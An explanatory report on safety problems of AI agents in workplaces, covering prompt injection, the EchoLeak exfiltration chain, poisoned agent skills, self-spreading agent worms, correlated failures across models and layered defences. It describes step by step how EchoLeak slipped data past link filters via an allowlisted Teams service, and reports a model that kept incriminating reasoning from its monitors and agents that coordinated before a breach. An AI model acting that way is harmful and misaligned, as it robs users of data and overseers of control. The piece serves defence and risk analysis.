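# AI agents in everyday work: safety problems and why wide deployment raises the stakes

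## What AI agents do at work and how they can be turned against their users

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software, such as a mailbox, a web browser, a code editor or a company's accounts system, and running it repeatedly until the task is complete. *Agents in the Wild* (Yang, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes how these systems moved rapidly from research prototypes into daily use in software engineering, scientific discovery and finance. By the autumn of 2026, tens of millions of people were using one every week. An agent that can read and send a user's email can do damage that a chatbot cannot, either through its own mistakes or because an outsider has found a way to steer it.

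### One task, step by step

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find the latest invoice from a flooring supplier, check it against the purchase order and tell the supplier when payment will go out. Before the model produces anything, the program around it, called the harness, combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the manager's request into a single text. This text is the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input at a given step.

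The model first outputs a tool call, which is a request to run an action outside the model. This one contains the name of the mail-search tool and the name of the supplier. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so the harness runs the search, adds the results to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The model then outputs a call to open the attachment on the newest message, and the harness adds the text of the invoice to the context. Another call fetches the purchase order from a shared drive. With both documents in the context, the model writes a comparison, drafts a reply and calls the mail tool to send it. The loop ends when the model outputs no further tool call, only a message telling the manager that the job is done.

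The model decides the order of those steps as it goes, choosing each action based on what is in its context, so it can handle an invoice that arrived as a photograph or an order filed in the wrong folder. Larger systems divide the work among components. In finance, Yang and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which one component plans, another executes and another verifies. In either design, by the time the reply goes out, much of the context is text written by the supplier, or by somebody who has got into the supplier's mail account, rather than by the manager.

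### What an agent can reach, and who lets it

A work agent can reach whatever its user or employer has connected to it, usually starting with mail, calendars and shared files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a study of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, explains that this assistant for Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs can read an employee's mail and the files the employee can open. A coding agent works in a folder of source code and can run commands there, often with the same rights as the developer who started it. A browser agent clicks and types in web pages. If it runs in the user's own browser, it can act on any site where the user is logged in, such as a bank, payroll service or airline, and those sites have no easy way to distinguish its clicks from a person's. An agent that can reach a checkout page with a stored card can also buy things.

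Agents usually get permission for all this in advance. A user connects a mailbox by accepting a consent screen once, and the connection stays open for later tasks. A company administrator may do this for everybody. An agent may use the user's access rights, as Copilot does, or have its own identity. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it was opening more than 650,000 actions to agents in Dynamics 365, its software for sales, finance, supply chains and customer service. These agents work under the same permissions and audit trails as any other user of the application. Microsoft's Agent 365 extends a company's existing identity and security controls to the agents the company builds.

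Many products supplement these standing permissions with approval prompts, where the agent pauses to ask a person to allow an action, typically before it sends, deletes or pays for something. Users can often turn the prompts off for one kind of action or for a whole session.

Standing permissions rarely limit an agent to the purpose for which the user gave it access. If an office manager connects a mailbox so that an agent can find an invoice, the agent can also open messages about salaries for as long as the task runs.

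### How many people use agents

The counts are most concrete for coding, because coding agents leave traces in a project's records. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and review code, counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that an agent had first drafted, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which other people can review, rewrite or reject before it goes in. Agents began more than 40 per cent of September's pull requests, up from 17 per cent in March. The number begun by agents rose about sixfold over that period, so the total number, including those begun by people, must have more than doubled.

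In July Microsoft had said that one in three pull requests "involve" an agent, which is a looser test. It also said that GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, had 50 million users, but not how many were active in a given month. Copilot began as a tool for completing lines of code, so the number probably includes many people who never give it a whole task.

OpenAI's Codex began as a coding agent but is now also used for other office work, and the company's newer ChatGPT Work takes on general tasks. On 2 June, OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth were knowledge workers outside software development, who mainly used it to produce reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. On 21 July, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had 10 million users, nearly double the number at the start of that month,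 as 鲍 reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*. By the end of September, the two had more than 35 million weekly users, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report from OpenAI's developer conference, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is only about 3 per cent of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI claims overall in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). These counts don't show how much work the agents do, since a weekly user may have run one short task or dozens in parallel.

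By July 2026, Microsoft had sold more than 30 million user licences, or seats, for Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) put the number of paid Microsoft 365 seats of all kinds at 470 million in October, so roughly one seat in sixteen included Copilot. Some of the buyers handle very sensitive material. NHS England, for example, is rolling Copilot out to 505,000 clinicians and staff. Seat numbers don't measure how often employees use Copilot, or whether they use it for anything beyond chat. Cowork, the part of Copilot that carries out multi-step tasks, became generally available only in June 2026. Microsoft gave no new user count in October, but it said that daily users had risen by nearly 50 per cent in a quarter and that automated tasks had nearly doubled since July (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Agent 365 had nearly 40 million registered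 agents by July, but that figure is a count of software rather than users, and it may include agents that hardly ever run.

None of these figures separates out browser agents, so they don't show how many people let an agent act inside their logged-in sessions. They all come from companies with agents to sell, and each company chose what to count. Still, the growth is hard to doubt. The number of people using OpenAI's agents more than tripled in ten weeks. The products are also changing, and both companies now offer agents that keep running. Microsoft introduced what it calls Autopilots, which include an always-on personal agent, and OpenAI announced agents that take on "ongoing responsibilities". Such an agent keeps opening new mail and new pages while its user is busy with something else.

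### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. Somebody might add a sentence meant for the agent, not the manager, to the attached flooring invoice, perhaps in white letters on a white page. The harness adds the invoice's text to the context as it would any other result, and the model produces its next step from the whole context, including the planted sentence.

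The attack works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the manager's request and the supplier's invoice as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and they work only as well as the model has learned to use them. Nothing in the format itself stops the model from treating a line in a tool result as a command. Researchers report the share of attack attempts that succeed as the attack success rate.

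SQL injection is a related attack on older software. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written site runs it. Programmers learned to send the site's command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the contents can never run as a command. Reddy and Gujral explain that defenses of this type do not carry over to AI agents, because a program can test structured input against a fixed pattern, but an instruction in natural language can take almost any form, including a polite request.

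Better filters would not remove a further difficulty, which is that agents often have good reason to act on what they read. If a supplier's email asks for the reply to go to a new address, a manager may well want the agent to comply, but the same request from a thief would look identical. To tell the two apart, the agent needs to know things about the sender and the manager's wishes that may not be in its context.

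The research goes back to 2022, when Perez and Ribeiro described two main types of attack. Goal hijacking replaces the intended task with the attacker's, and prompt leaking extracts hidden instructions or data. The next year, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection. They hid text in a web page, and a chatbot that read the page broke its developer's rules. This is the form that threatens agents at work, because the attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only to something the agent will open. By 2025 the OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that ranks software risks, had put prompt injection first on its list of risks for applications built on language models.

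### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data to an outsider. They called the attack EchoLeak. According to Reddy and Gujral's reconstruction, it starts with a single email, and the sender needs no account at the target company, no malware and no infected attachment. The email is worded like routine business correspondence to a human reader, which gets it past the classifier Microsoft had installed to catch injected instructions. The attack works even if the employee never opens the email.

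Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about a project. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. The passages include the stranger's email, so the model receives internal documents and outside instructions as one stream of text. It follows the instructions, picking out sensitive details from the context and writing them into the web address of a link in its answer. It doesn't mention the email, because the instructions also told it not to.

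The attack still had to get the data out of the company, past Microsoft's safeguards. Copilot's software removed external links from answers, but the filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link and missed a less common notation. A link also needed somebody to click on it, so the researchers had the model present the address as that of an image, which the program displaying the answer would fetch automatically. That program loaded images only from approved domains, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The image request went to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the stolen text inside the address, and the employee saw at most a broken image.

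Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft partly repaired it in April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June 2025. It had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

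The only people known to have run the EchoLeak attack are the researchers who reported it, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of an attacker's prompt injection causing real data theft from a product in service. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, treated it as an extended variant of an attack already familiar from a dozen products, except that the user no longer had to click a link for data to leak. Willison sees the same danger in any system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send information out.

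Copilot had only a limited form of that last ingredient. It could not send an email on its own, so the attack had to go through links, images and Teams, which would be unnecessary against an agent with a mail tool. Another defense is to keep outsiders' text away from the model. Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some settings, but Reddy and Gujral note that a Copilot restricted in this way may overlook information that its user wanted.

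### Hostile content, plain error and overreach

EchoLeak depended on hostile content, meaning a web page, email, document or tool output that someone wrote to make an agent act against its user. Agents can also do harm without an attacker.

Much of that harm comes from plain error. The agent reads 1,400 as 14,000, opens last year's purchase order, or promises the supplier a payment date that appears in neither document. Yang and colleagues list hallucination (output with no basis in the facts), deadlocks, drift and cascading errors among the failures of deployed agents. Errors cascade because each result in the loop stays in the context and the model builds its later steps on it, so a wrong figure at the start can turn up in the comparison, the reply and the accounts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that leading systems still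 had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. Designers respond by having components check each other and by setting points at which the agent hands the task back to a person.

An agent overreaches when it does more than its user authorised in order to finish a task. As with an error, no attacker is involved, but overreach can achieve what the user wanted in a way the user never allowed. Suppose the invoice and the purchase order differ by a small sum, and the manager asked only for a check and a reply. The agent overreaches if it edits the purchase order to make the figures match. It also overreaches if it finds a saved password and uses it to pay the bill from the accounts system, even if the payment is correct.

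Some cases are hard to classify. People seldom list what they forbid, so deciding whether an agent overreached may depend on what a sensible colleague would have assumed. An out-of-date instruction sheet on a shared drive can mislead an agent just as a planted one can, but the result is an error because nobody wrote the sheet to work against the user. The distinction still matters in practice because different problems need different remedies. A filter that catches planted instructions won't correct a misread figure, and more accurate reading won't keep an agent from using a password it should have left alone. The outcome alone doesn't establish the cause either. If money has gone to the wrong account, an investigator has to trace the context step by step to find out what information the agent had when it made the payment and who wrote it.

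## Why wide use turns rare failures into regular ones

A failure can be very rare in any one agent's work and still happen somewhere every day, because so many agents are working. People who disagree about how dangerous agents are mostly accept the reasoning behind this. If p is the probability that a single task ends in failure and N is the number of tasks, the expected number of failures is N × p. Each task avoids failure with probability 1 − p, so if the tasks are independent, all N avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

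Suppose an agent fails once in a million tasks and people give it 10 million tasks a day. That volume is realistic, since the 35 million weekly users OpenAI reported for its agents in September would reach it if each assigned two tasks a week. The expected number of failures is 10,000,000 × 0.000001, or ten a day. On most days the count would be between four and sixteen, and a day with no failures would occur about once in sixty years.

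Now suppose the developer had tried the agent on 1,000 tasks before releasing it. The chance of seeing even one failure would be 1 − 0.999999^1,000, or about 0.1 per cent. With 100,000 tasks the chance would be about 10 per cent, and even a test of a million tasks would show no failure more than a third of the time. An office manager who gives the agent ten tasks a day would wait 274 years, on average, to see a failure, and could reasonably call the agent reliable even though it fails for ten other people every day.

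The formula doesn't account for how serious each failure is. Ten wrong dates are a nuisance if they are in drafts that somebody will read before sending, but ten payments a day to thieves would be a serious problem for any company that sold the agent.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation needs a clear definition of failure and a constant value of p. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) showed how much the definition matters. Its method comes from hardware engineering, where testers strain a component to expose hidden faults. Broadwater ran 90 prompts, covering eighteen kinds of risk such as fraud and privacy violations, 100 times each through several language models. Another model then labelled every response.

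Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 on a conventional safety test with three responses to each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. The two models differed much more clearly in the repeated runs, but the size of the gap depended on what Broadwater counted.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B, failures per 100,000 responses | GPT-OSS-20B, failures per 100,000 responses | Ratio |
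|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.3 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Harmful content, no clear refusal or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

The responses are the same in every row. Gemma often did not clearly refuse harmful requests, while GPT-OSS seldom failed in that way but produced gibberish about 6 per cent of the time. The "no clear refusal" label included responses that steered the user towards something safer, which many people would not call a failure. These rates are weak evidence about office work, because the prompts were meant to be risky and the models only wrote text. But failure is also hard to define in office work. If an agent edits a purchase order to match an invoice, one company may record a failure while another may be pleased with the time saved.

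The value of p does not stay fixed either. It can change with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Broadwater found that GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8 per cent to about 3 per cent when the temperature was raised from 0 to 0.8. Developers also update their models and users bring new kinds of task, so a measured rate may be wrong a few months later.

Broadwater treats N × p as a first approximation that leaves out correlated failures and adversaries. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures, because averages add up whether or not the failures are linked. But it does affect the chance of at least one failure and how bad the worst day will be. Correlation and adversaries both become more important as more people use agents.

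### Attackers choose where to strike

An ordinary error affects whichever task happens to trigger it, but an attacker can look for the people most vulnerable to an attack, such as those who have turned off approval prompts or are still running an old version. Suppose an attack works one time in ten against 1 per cent of users and never against the rest. Its average success rate across all users is one in 1,000, but an attacker who can identify the vulnerable 1 per cent will succeed one time in ten.

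Attackers can also keep trying, changing the wording as they go. If an attack works on one attempt in fifty, 100 independent attempts give an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, unless the early failures alert somebody.

Wide use also makes attacks more profitable. Writing a malicious email takes about the same effort whether 10,000 people or 35 million use the agent it targets, and sending more copies costs almost nothing. An attack that succeeds against one user in a million wouldn't be worth sending to 10,000 people, but it would succeed against about 35 people if sent to 35 million. The number of potential victims is even larger when an attack written for one company's model also works on another's.

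There is little direct evidence that attackers respond to this incentive, but one campaign from 2026 fits it well. The attackers used skills, which are packages of instructions that teach an agent how to do a particular job. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, researchers at Zenity Labs found that attackers had copied existing skills on skills.sh, a public registry, and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. After the copies had been downloaded many times, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and send them out.

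One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. The number of users may be different, and Zenity could not say how many of them lost anything. But the attackers evidently thought it was worth waiting for a large audience. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that it believed attackers were holding for later use.

### Agents that fail together

If 1,000 firms each use an agent with a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day, and the risks are independent, one firm a day has a failure on average. Over a third of days pass without any, and a day with more than five comes about once in five years. If all 1,000 firms instead depend on the same model, and the only danger is a fault in that model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing failures on a given day, the average is still one failure a day. But all 1,000 firms fail together on about one day in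 1,000, and none fail on the other days.

This is a shared failure, a fault that hits many agents at once because they use the same model, software or content. It is harder to cope with than the same number of scattered failures because everybody needs help on the same day. It is also harder to anticipate. A year without a failure at any of the 1,000 firms would be practically impossible if their risks were independent, but has a 69 per cent chance with the shared fault, so a clean record is little evidence of safety. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this reasoning to banks and markets, where a fleet of agents may exceed an institution's tolerance for loss even though each agent looks acceptable by itself.

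Most real cases will fall somewhere between these extremes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the variance of a group's average deviation from the correct action:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's deviations, and ρ is the average correlation between any two agents. Adding agents shrinks the part of the formula that is divided by N, but not ρσ². For the 1,000 firms, a ρ of just 0.01 would make the variance of the daily failure count eleven times what it would be if the firms' failures were independent.

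To measure the correlation between models, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and subtracted the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining behaviour was so strongly correlated that averaging any number of models could remove only about half of a single model's variance. The correlation was higher between more capable models.

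The same team then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who acted at random. When the models had accurate information, prices came closer to the true value as the number of models increased. The researchers also showed every model the same commentary, claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were models, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 placed orders in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the commentary was neutral. The market was very simple, and the commentary told the models what to do. But office agents can also all read the same misleading page, and having more agents would not protect against that either.

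### How alike are different models?

Using models from several developers may not prevent shared failures, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and checked how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent that random guessing among the wrong answers would produce. On the one with 349 models, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random guessing.

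Models that shared a company or an underlying architecture agreed on more wrong answers. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Ross and colleagues likewise found that correlation rose with ability, but found no significant effect of sharing a developer. They compared only 21 pairs of models, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Kim's team also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

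Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from the available set, about 20 per cent got none. An applicant whom one model underrates can't count on another firm's model to correct the mistake. The same problem can affect a system in which one model checks another's work, since the checker may approve an error it would have made itself.

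Some measurements make models look more alike than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But a forecast's error depends partly on what happened. If an event surprises everyone, all the forecasters will be wrong in the same direction, whether or not they have anything in common. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" every time would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this objection more generally. Models that all do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones will agree more than simple chance predicts, so how much agreement counts as "excess" depends on the baseline a researcher chooses.

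Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter baseline in a later study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They used other models' responses to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, then looked for pairs of models that still shared more errors than expected. They used file compression to predict which pairs would do so. If two models' responses to the same prompt have a lot of structure in common, a compression program can store them in less space together than separately.

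Across 38 models and ten sets of benchmark questions, pairs of models farther apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers, although the relationship was modest. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for their diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Mixing models can therefore help, but a buyer can't assume that models from different brands will fail independently.

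All of this research used questions, forecasts or simulated trades rather than agents doing office work. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described evidence of correlated failures in deployed multi-agent systems as limited. The clearest examples since then have involved the software and suppliers around the models.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

Agents built on different models can have the same flaw in their surrounding software. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google. The agents were supposed to install only the version of a plug-in that a marketplace had approved, but none checked that the code they received matched that version (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*). An attacker could therefore run code on a developer's machine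 without the developer clicking anything.

A supplier can also be the common weakness. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, discovered on 6 October that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber, Notion and the coding-tool company Cursor each traced its own incident to Fireworks. Uber lost driver's licence data, and Notion lost transcripts of conversations with its AI. At Cursor, the intruder tampered with software that other people's agents depended on.

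Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from 13 November, describes how the attack happened. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a store of coding-agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what agents did. The attacker obtained the key and copied the traces. A small number of them contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to get into several of the company's internal tools, which held more credentials.

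On 29 October the attacker used one of those credentials to place altered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Cursor's extension marketplace. Anthropic had not published the copies, and its own product had no flaw. The attacker changed only the marketplace's cache, the stored copies it served for download, so the original source of the extension remained clean. For about 11 hours, developers who requested particular versions could receive a malicious copy. Cursor said no more than 5,000 people were affected.

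The extension collected details about the computer and sent them to the attacker. It also tried to open a permanent back door so the attacker could log in later. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, published on the day of the attack, this would usually have failed because the code contained errors and needed administrator rights that it didn't have on most machines. A more careful attacker could have done much more damage with the same access.

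The malicious code was ordinary software that didn't need to fool a language model, and similar attacks on popular programs are much older than AI agents. Agents still contributed to this one, because the records of their work held the credentials that got the attacker further into Cursor, and Claude Code's popularity presumably made its extension an attractive choice. The 5,000 developers were all at risk on the same morning because they shared a download source, and this would be true even if they worked and chose their models independently.

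### Faults that pass from agent to agent

Agents can also pass a fault on to one another. If one agent's output becomes part of another's context, it can include a hostile instruction. For example, an attacker might send an email containing text that tells an assistant to copy that text into its replies. The recipients' assistants then read the text and copy it into their own replies.

Whether such an attack dies out or grows depends on how many other agents each affected agent goes on to affect. Suppose each one sends the text to 20 people, and it works on one in five of the assistants that read it. If 5 per cent of the recipients have such an assistant, each affected agent leads to 20 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.2 new cases, and the attack soon dies out. If wider use raises that share to half, the same attack leads to two new cases per affected agent, and the number of new cases doubles at every step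 until somebody intervenes or the attack runs out of targets.

Researchers showed in 2024 that malicious prompts can spread from one AI system to another. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces the idea to Morris II, which used self-copying prompts to spread between applications built on language models, and to Prompt Infection, which passed malicious instructions directly from one model to another. RAGworm, published in 2025, spread between email assistants through the messages they retrieved and forwarded.

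The 2026 experiments used agents with much more freedom to act. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a single message was enough to start an attack. The affected agent rewrote its own core configuration, so the attack survived a restart, and then tried to pass the attack to every new agent it met. The researchers tested this in a controlled setting with five language models, so their results show that the attack is possible, not that it is spreading in real use. But they also examined publicly visible configurations of the same agent software and found that none had the controls enabled that could have stopped the spread.

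*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* extended the attack to several agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. The attack spread through files that agents save and later reload, so the instructions could take effect long after the original message was gone. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different threat, in which an attacker uses an agent to break into one computer after another, and the agent adapts its method to each. Firms that use no agents would also be exposed to this threat.

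Agents can also influence each other without an outside attacker. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an improvised message board before a breach of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Tieman and Markou note that hundreds of agents took part and few refused, and they suggest more generally that near-identical agents can fail together. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels.

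### What defenders gain from scale

Wide use can also help the people who protect agents, because it gives them more failures to study. A firm that runs 1,000 tasks a day would meet a one-in-a-million failure about once in three years, and might well dismiss it as a fluke. A developer that can observe 10 million tasks a day would see about ten such failures daily, and could compare them, find what they have in common and look for the same pattern elsewhere. Similarly, when attackers send one malicious email to thousands of people, the developer has thousands of chances to notice it.

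Developers can then repair every copy at once. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. When Cursor found the tampered extension, it blocked further downloads and closed the whole marketplace as a precaution. It also worked with a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline. This cut the connection to every affected computer, including those whose owners had not yet heard of the problem. Correlation between models also helps, since an improvement to a widely used model reaches everyone who uses it.

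How much a central fix helps depends on how quickly it comes. Cursor removed the extension after 11 hours, but Microsoft took about four months to close EchoLeak completely, and a criminal who had found the flaw in that time could have used it against any company with the same weakness. A central fix also can't always undo what has already happened on a user's computer. Cursor warned that removing the extension might not be enough, because the extension left behind separate scripts that kept running. Microsoft and Vercel, which owns the skills.sh registry, took down the malicious skills that Zenity had identified, but people who had already installed them had to delete them by hand.

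To learn from failures, a developer has to keep records of what agents did, but storing those records creates a security risk. The attacker got into Cursor through such a store. The records are also most useful for failures that somebody can recognise. A stolen password may set off an alarm, but if thousands of agents misread the same kind of invoice and nobody checks the payments, the developer may have no reason to search the records, even if they contain every example it needs.

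## The view that stronger models and gradual release can keep the risk acceptable

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer agents that they admit attackers can still hijack. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company still offers Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, and argues that developers can make attacks more expensive and less harmful by finding them before criminals do and fixing the weaknesses quickly.

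In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society can manage the risk because organisations take up new technology slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Unlike the developers' case, their argument doesn't depend on better defences. It could hold even if models remained as easy to fool as they are now, provided people hand over important work slowly enough.

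### Several layers of defence

Suppose a thief hides a line in the flooring supplier's invoice telling the agent to send the company's bank details to an outside address. The thief usually has to get past a classifier first, which is a program that labels content as harmless or suspicious. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes scanning all untrusted content that enters the model's context for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons. When the classifier flags something, the software adjusts how the model behaves.

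A classifier can fairly easily catch white text on a white page, but a plausible email is much harder to catch. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that filters on incoming content don't usually catch well-developed attacks, because recognising one is like recognising a lie, often without the necessary background. It reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looks like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, with a list of tasks, and tells the reader's AI assistant that it is fully authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing.

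If the classifier misses the planted line, the model may still ignore it. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages during training and rewards its model, Claude, for recognising and refusing them. This training is limited by the attacks developers can think of, so OpenAI built an automated attacker to find more. The company used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for success, to train a language model to hijack its browser agent.

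The automated attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. One injection it produced was an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains the agent against attacks that succeed, and by December 2025 it had sent a version trained this way to all Atlas users.

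Unlike a criminal, OpenAI can read the agent's private reasoning, and it can spend far more on computing. It says the automated attacker found strategies that its human testers and outside researchers had not reported. Anthropic, however, says human researchers consistently do better than automated systems at finding creative attacks. Both companies could be right about their own tools, in which case neither method finds everything.

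Another defence checks what the agent sends out. OpenAI's Safe Url detects when a link would carry information from the conversation to a third party. EchoLeak took out stolen data this way, inside a web address. When Safe Url detects such a link, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. The check doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording, so making an email more persuasive doesn't help it get past. But the check covers only information that leaves, and an agent that marks a false invoice as correct may not leak any.

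The last safeguard is often an approval prompt, which OpenAI's agents show before they buy something or send an email. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas also launched in October 2025 with a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a "Watch Mode" to keep people attentive on sensitive sites. Willison tried Watch Mode with GitHub and an online bank, and it didn't seem to start on either. Even when a prompt appears as it should, it helps only if people read it.

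Google combines similar defences in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) describes a second model that reviews each action the agent proposes and can reject it. The second model receives information about the action but not the raw web page, so text on the page cannot directly influence it. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 each for reporting serious flaws in the browser agent. These payments, known as bug bounties, give people who find a flaw a reason to tell the developer instead of selling it. The developer can then add the attack to its training and tests.

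If three layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. But an email that reads like ordinary business may get past both the classifier and the model for the same reason. If those two layers always fail together, one attack in 100 gets through. Adding a check on outgoing data should therefore help more than a second filter that looks for the same signs as the first.

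OpenAI relies on training and a separate monitoring system to guard against overreach. It extended the monitoring to the public version of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task automatically. ChatGPT or Codex may then ask the user to review the action. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its internal version of this monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

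However, better models can be harder to monitor, even as they become safer in other ways. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra respected security boundaries more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and resisted prompt injection much better. But Astra also had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage without being noticed, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had not seen Astra hide reasoning inside unrelated text, and most of its evidence of evasion came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade.

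### Release in stages

Developers also try to limit the damage from failures they have missed by giving a new agent to a few people first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the process into research, where models run in isolated environments called sandboxes, internal deployment to staff, and external deployment. Many products also go through a limited preview before general release. Anthropic first offered its Claude for Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. It opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan once its tests showed an attack success rate of about 1 per cent, which it said was still a "meaningful risk".

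The main argument for gradual release is that some failures appear only in real use. When Anthropic began the preview, it said that internal testing could not reproduce the full range of websites people visit and requests they make. Testers who create a mock mailbox, for example, are unlikely to give it nine years of unsorted mail, two suppliers with almost the same name and a forgotten forwarding rule.

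A preview is still small compared with general use. If 1,000 people each give an agent ten tasks a day for a month, the agent will do 300,000 tasks. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks would occur about 30 times, which is probably enough for somebody to notice. A failure that happens once in a million tasks would have only a 26 per cent chance of occurring at all.

Previews also reveal mistakes and overreach better than they reveal attacks, since criminals may wait until there are more users to target, as they did on skills.sh. A preview with few attacks may mean only that nobody has tried very hard yet. This is one reason the developers rely so heavily on automated attackers, which can attempt the attacks that a small preview doesn't attract.

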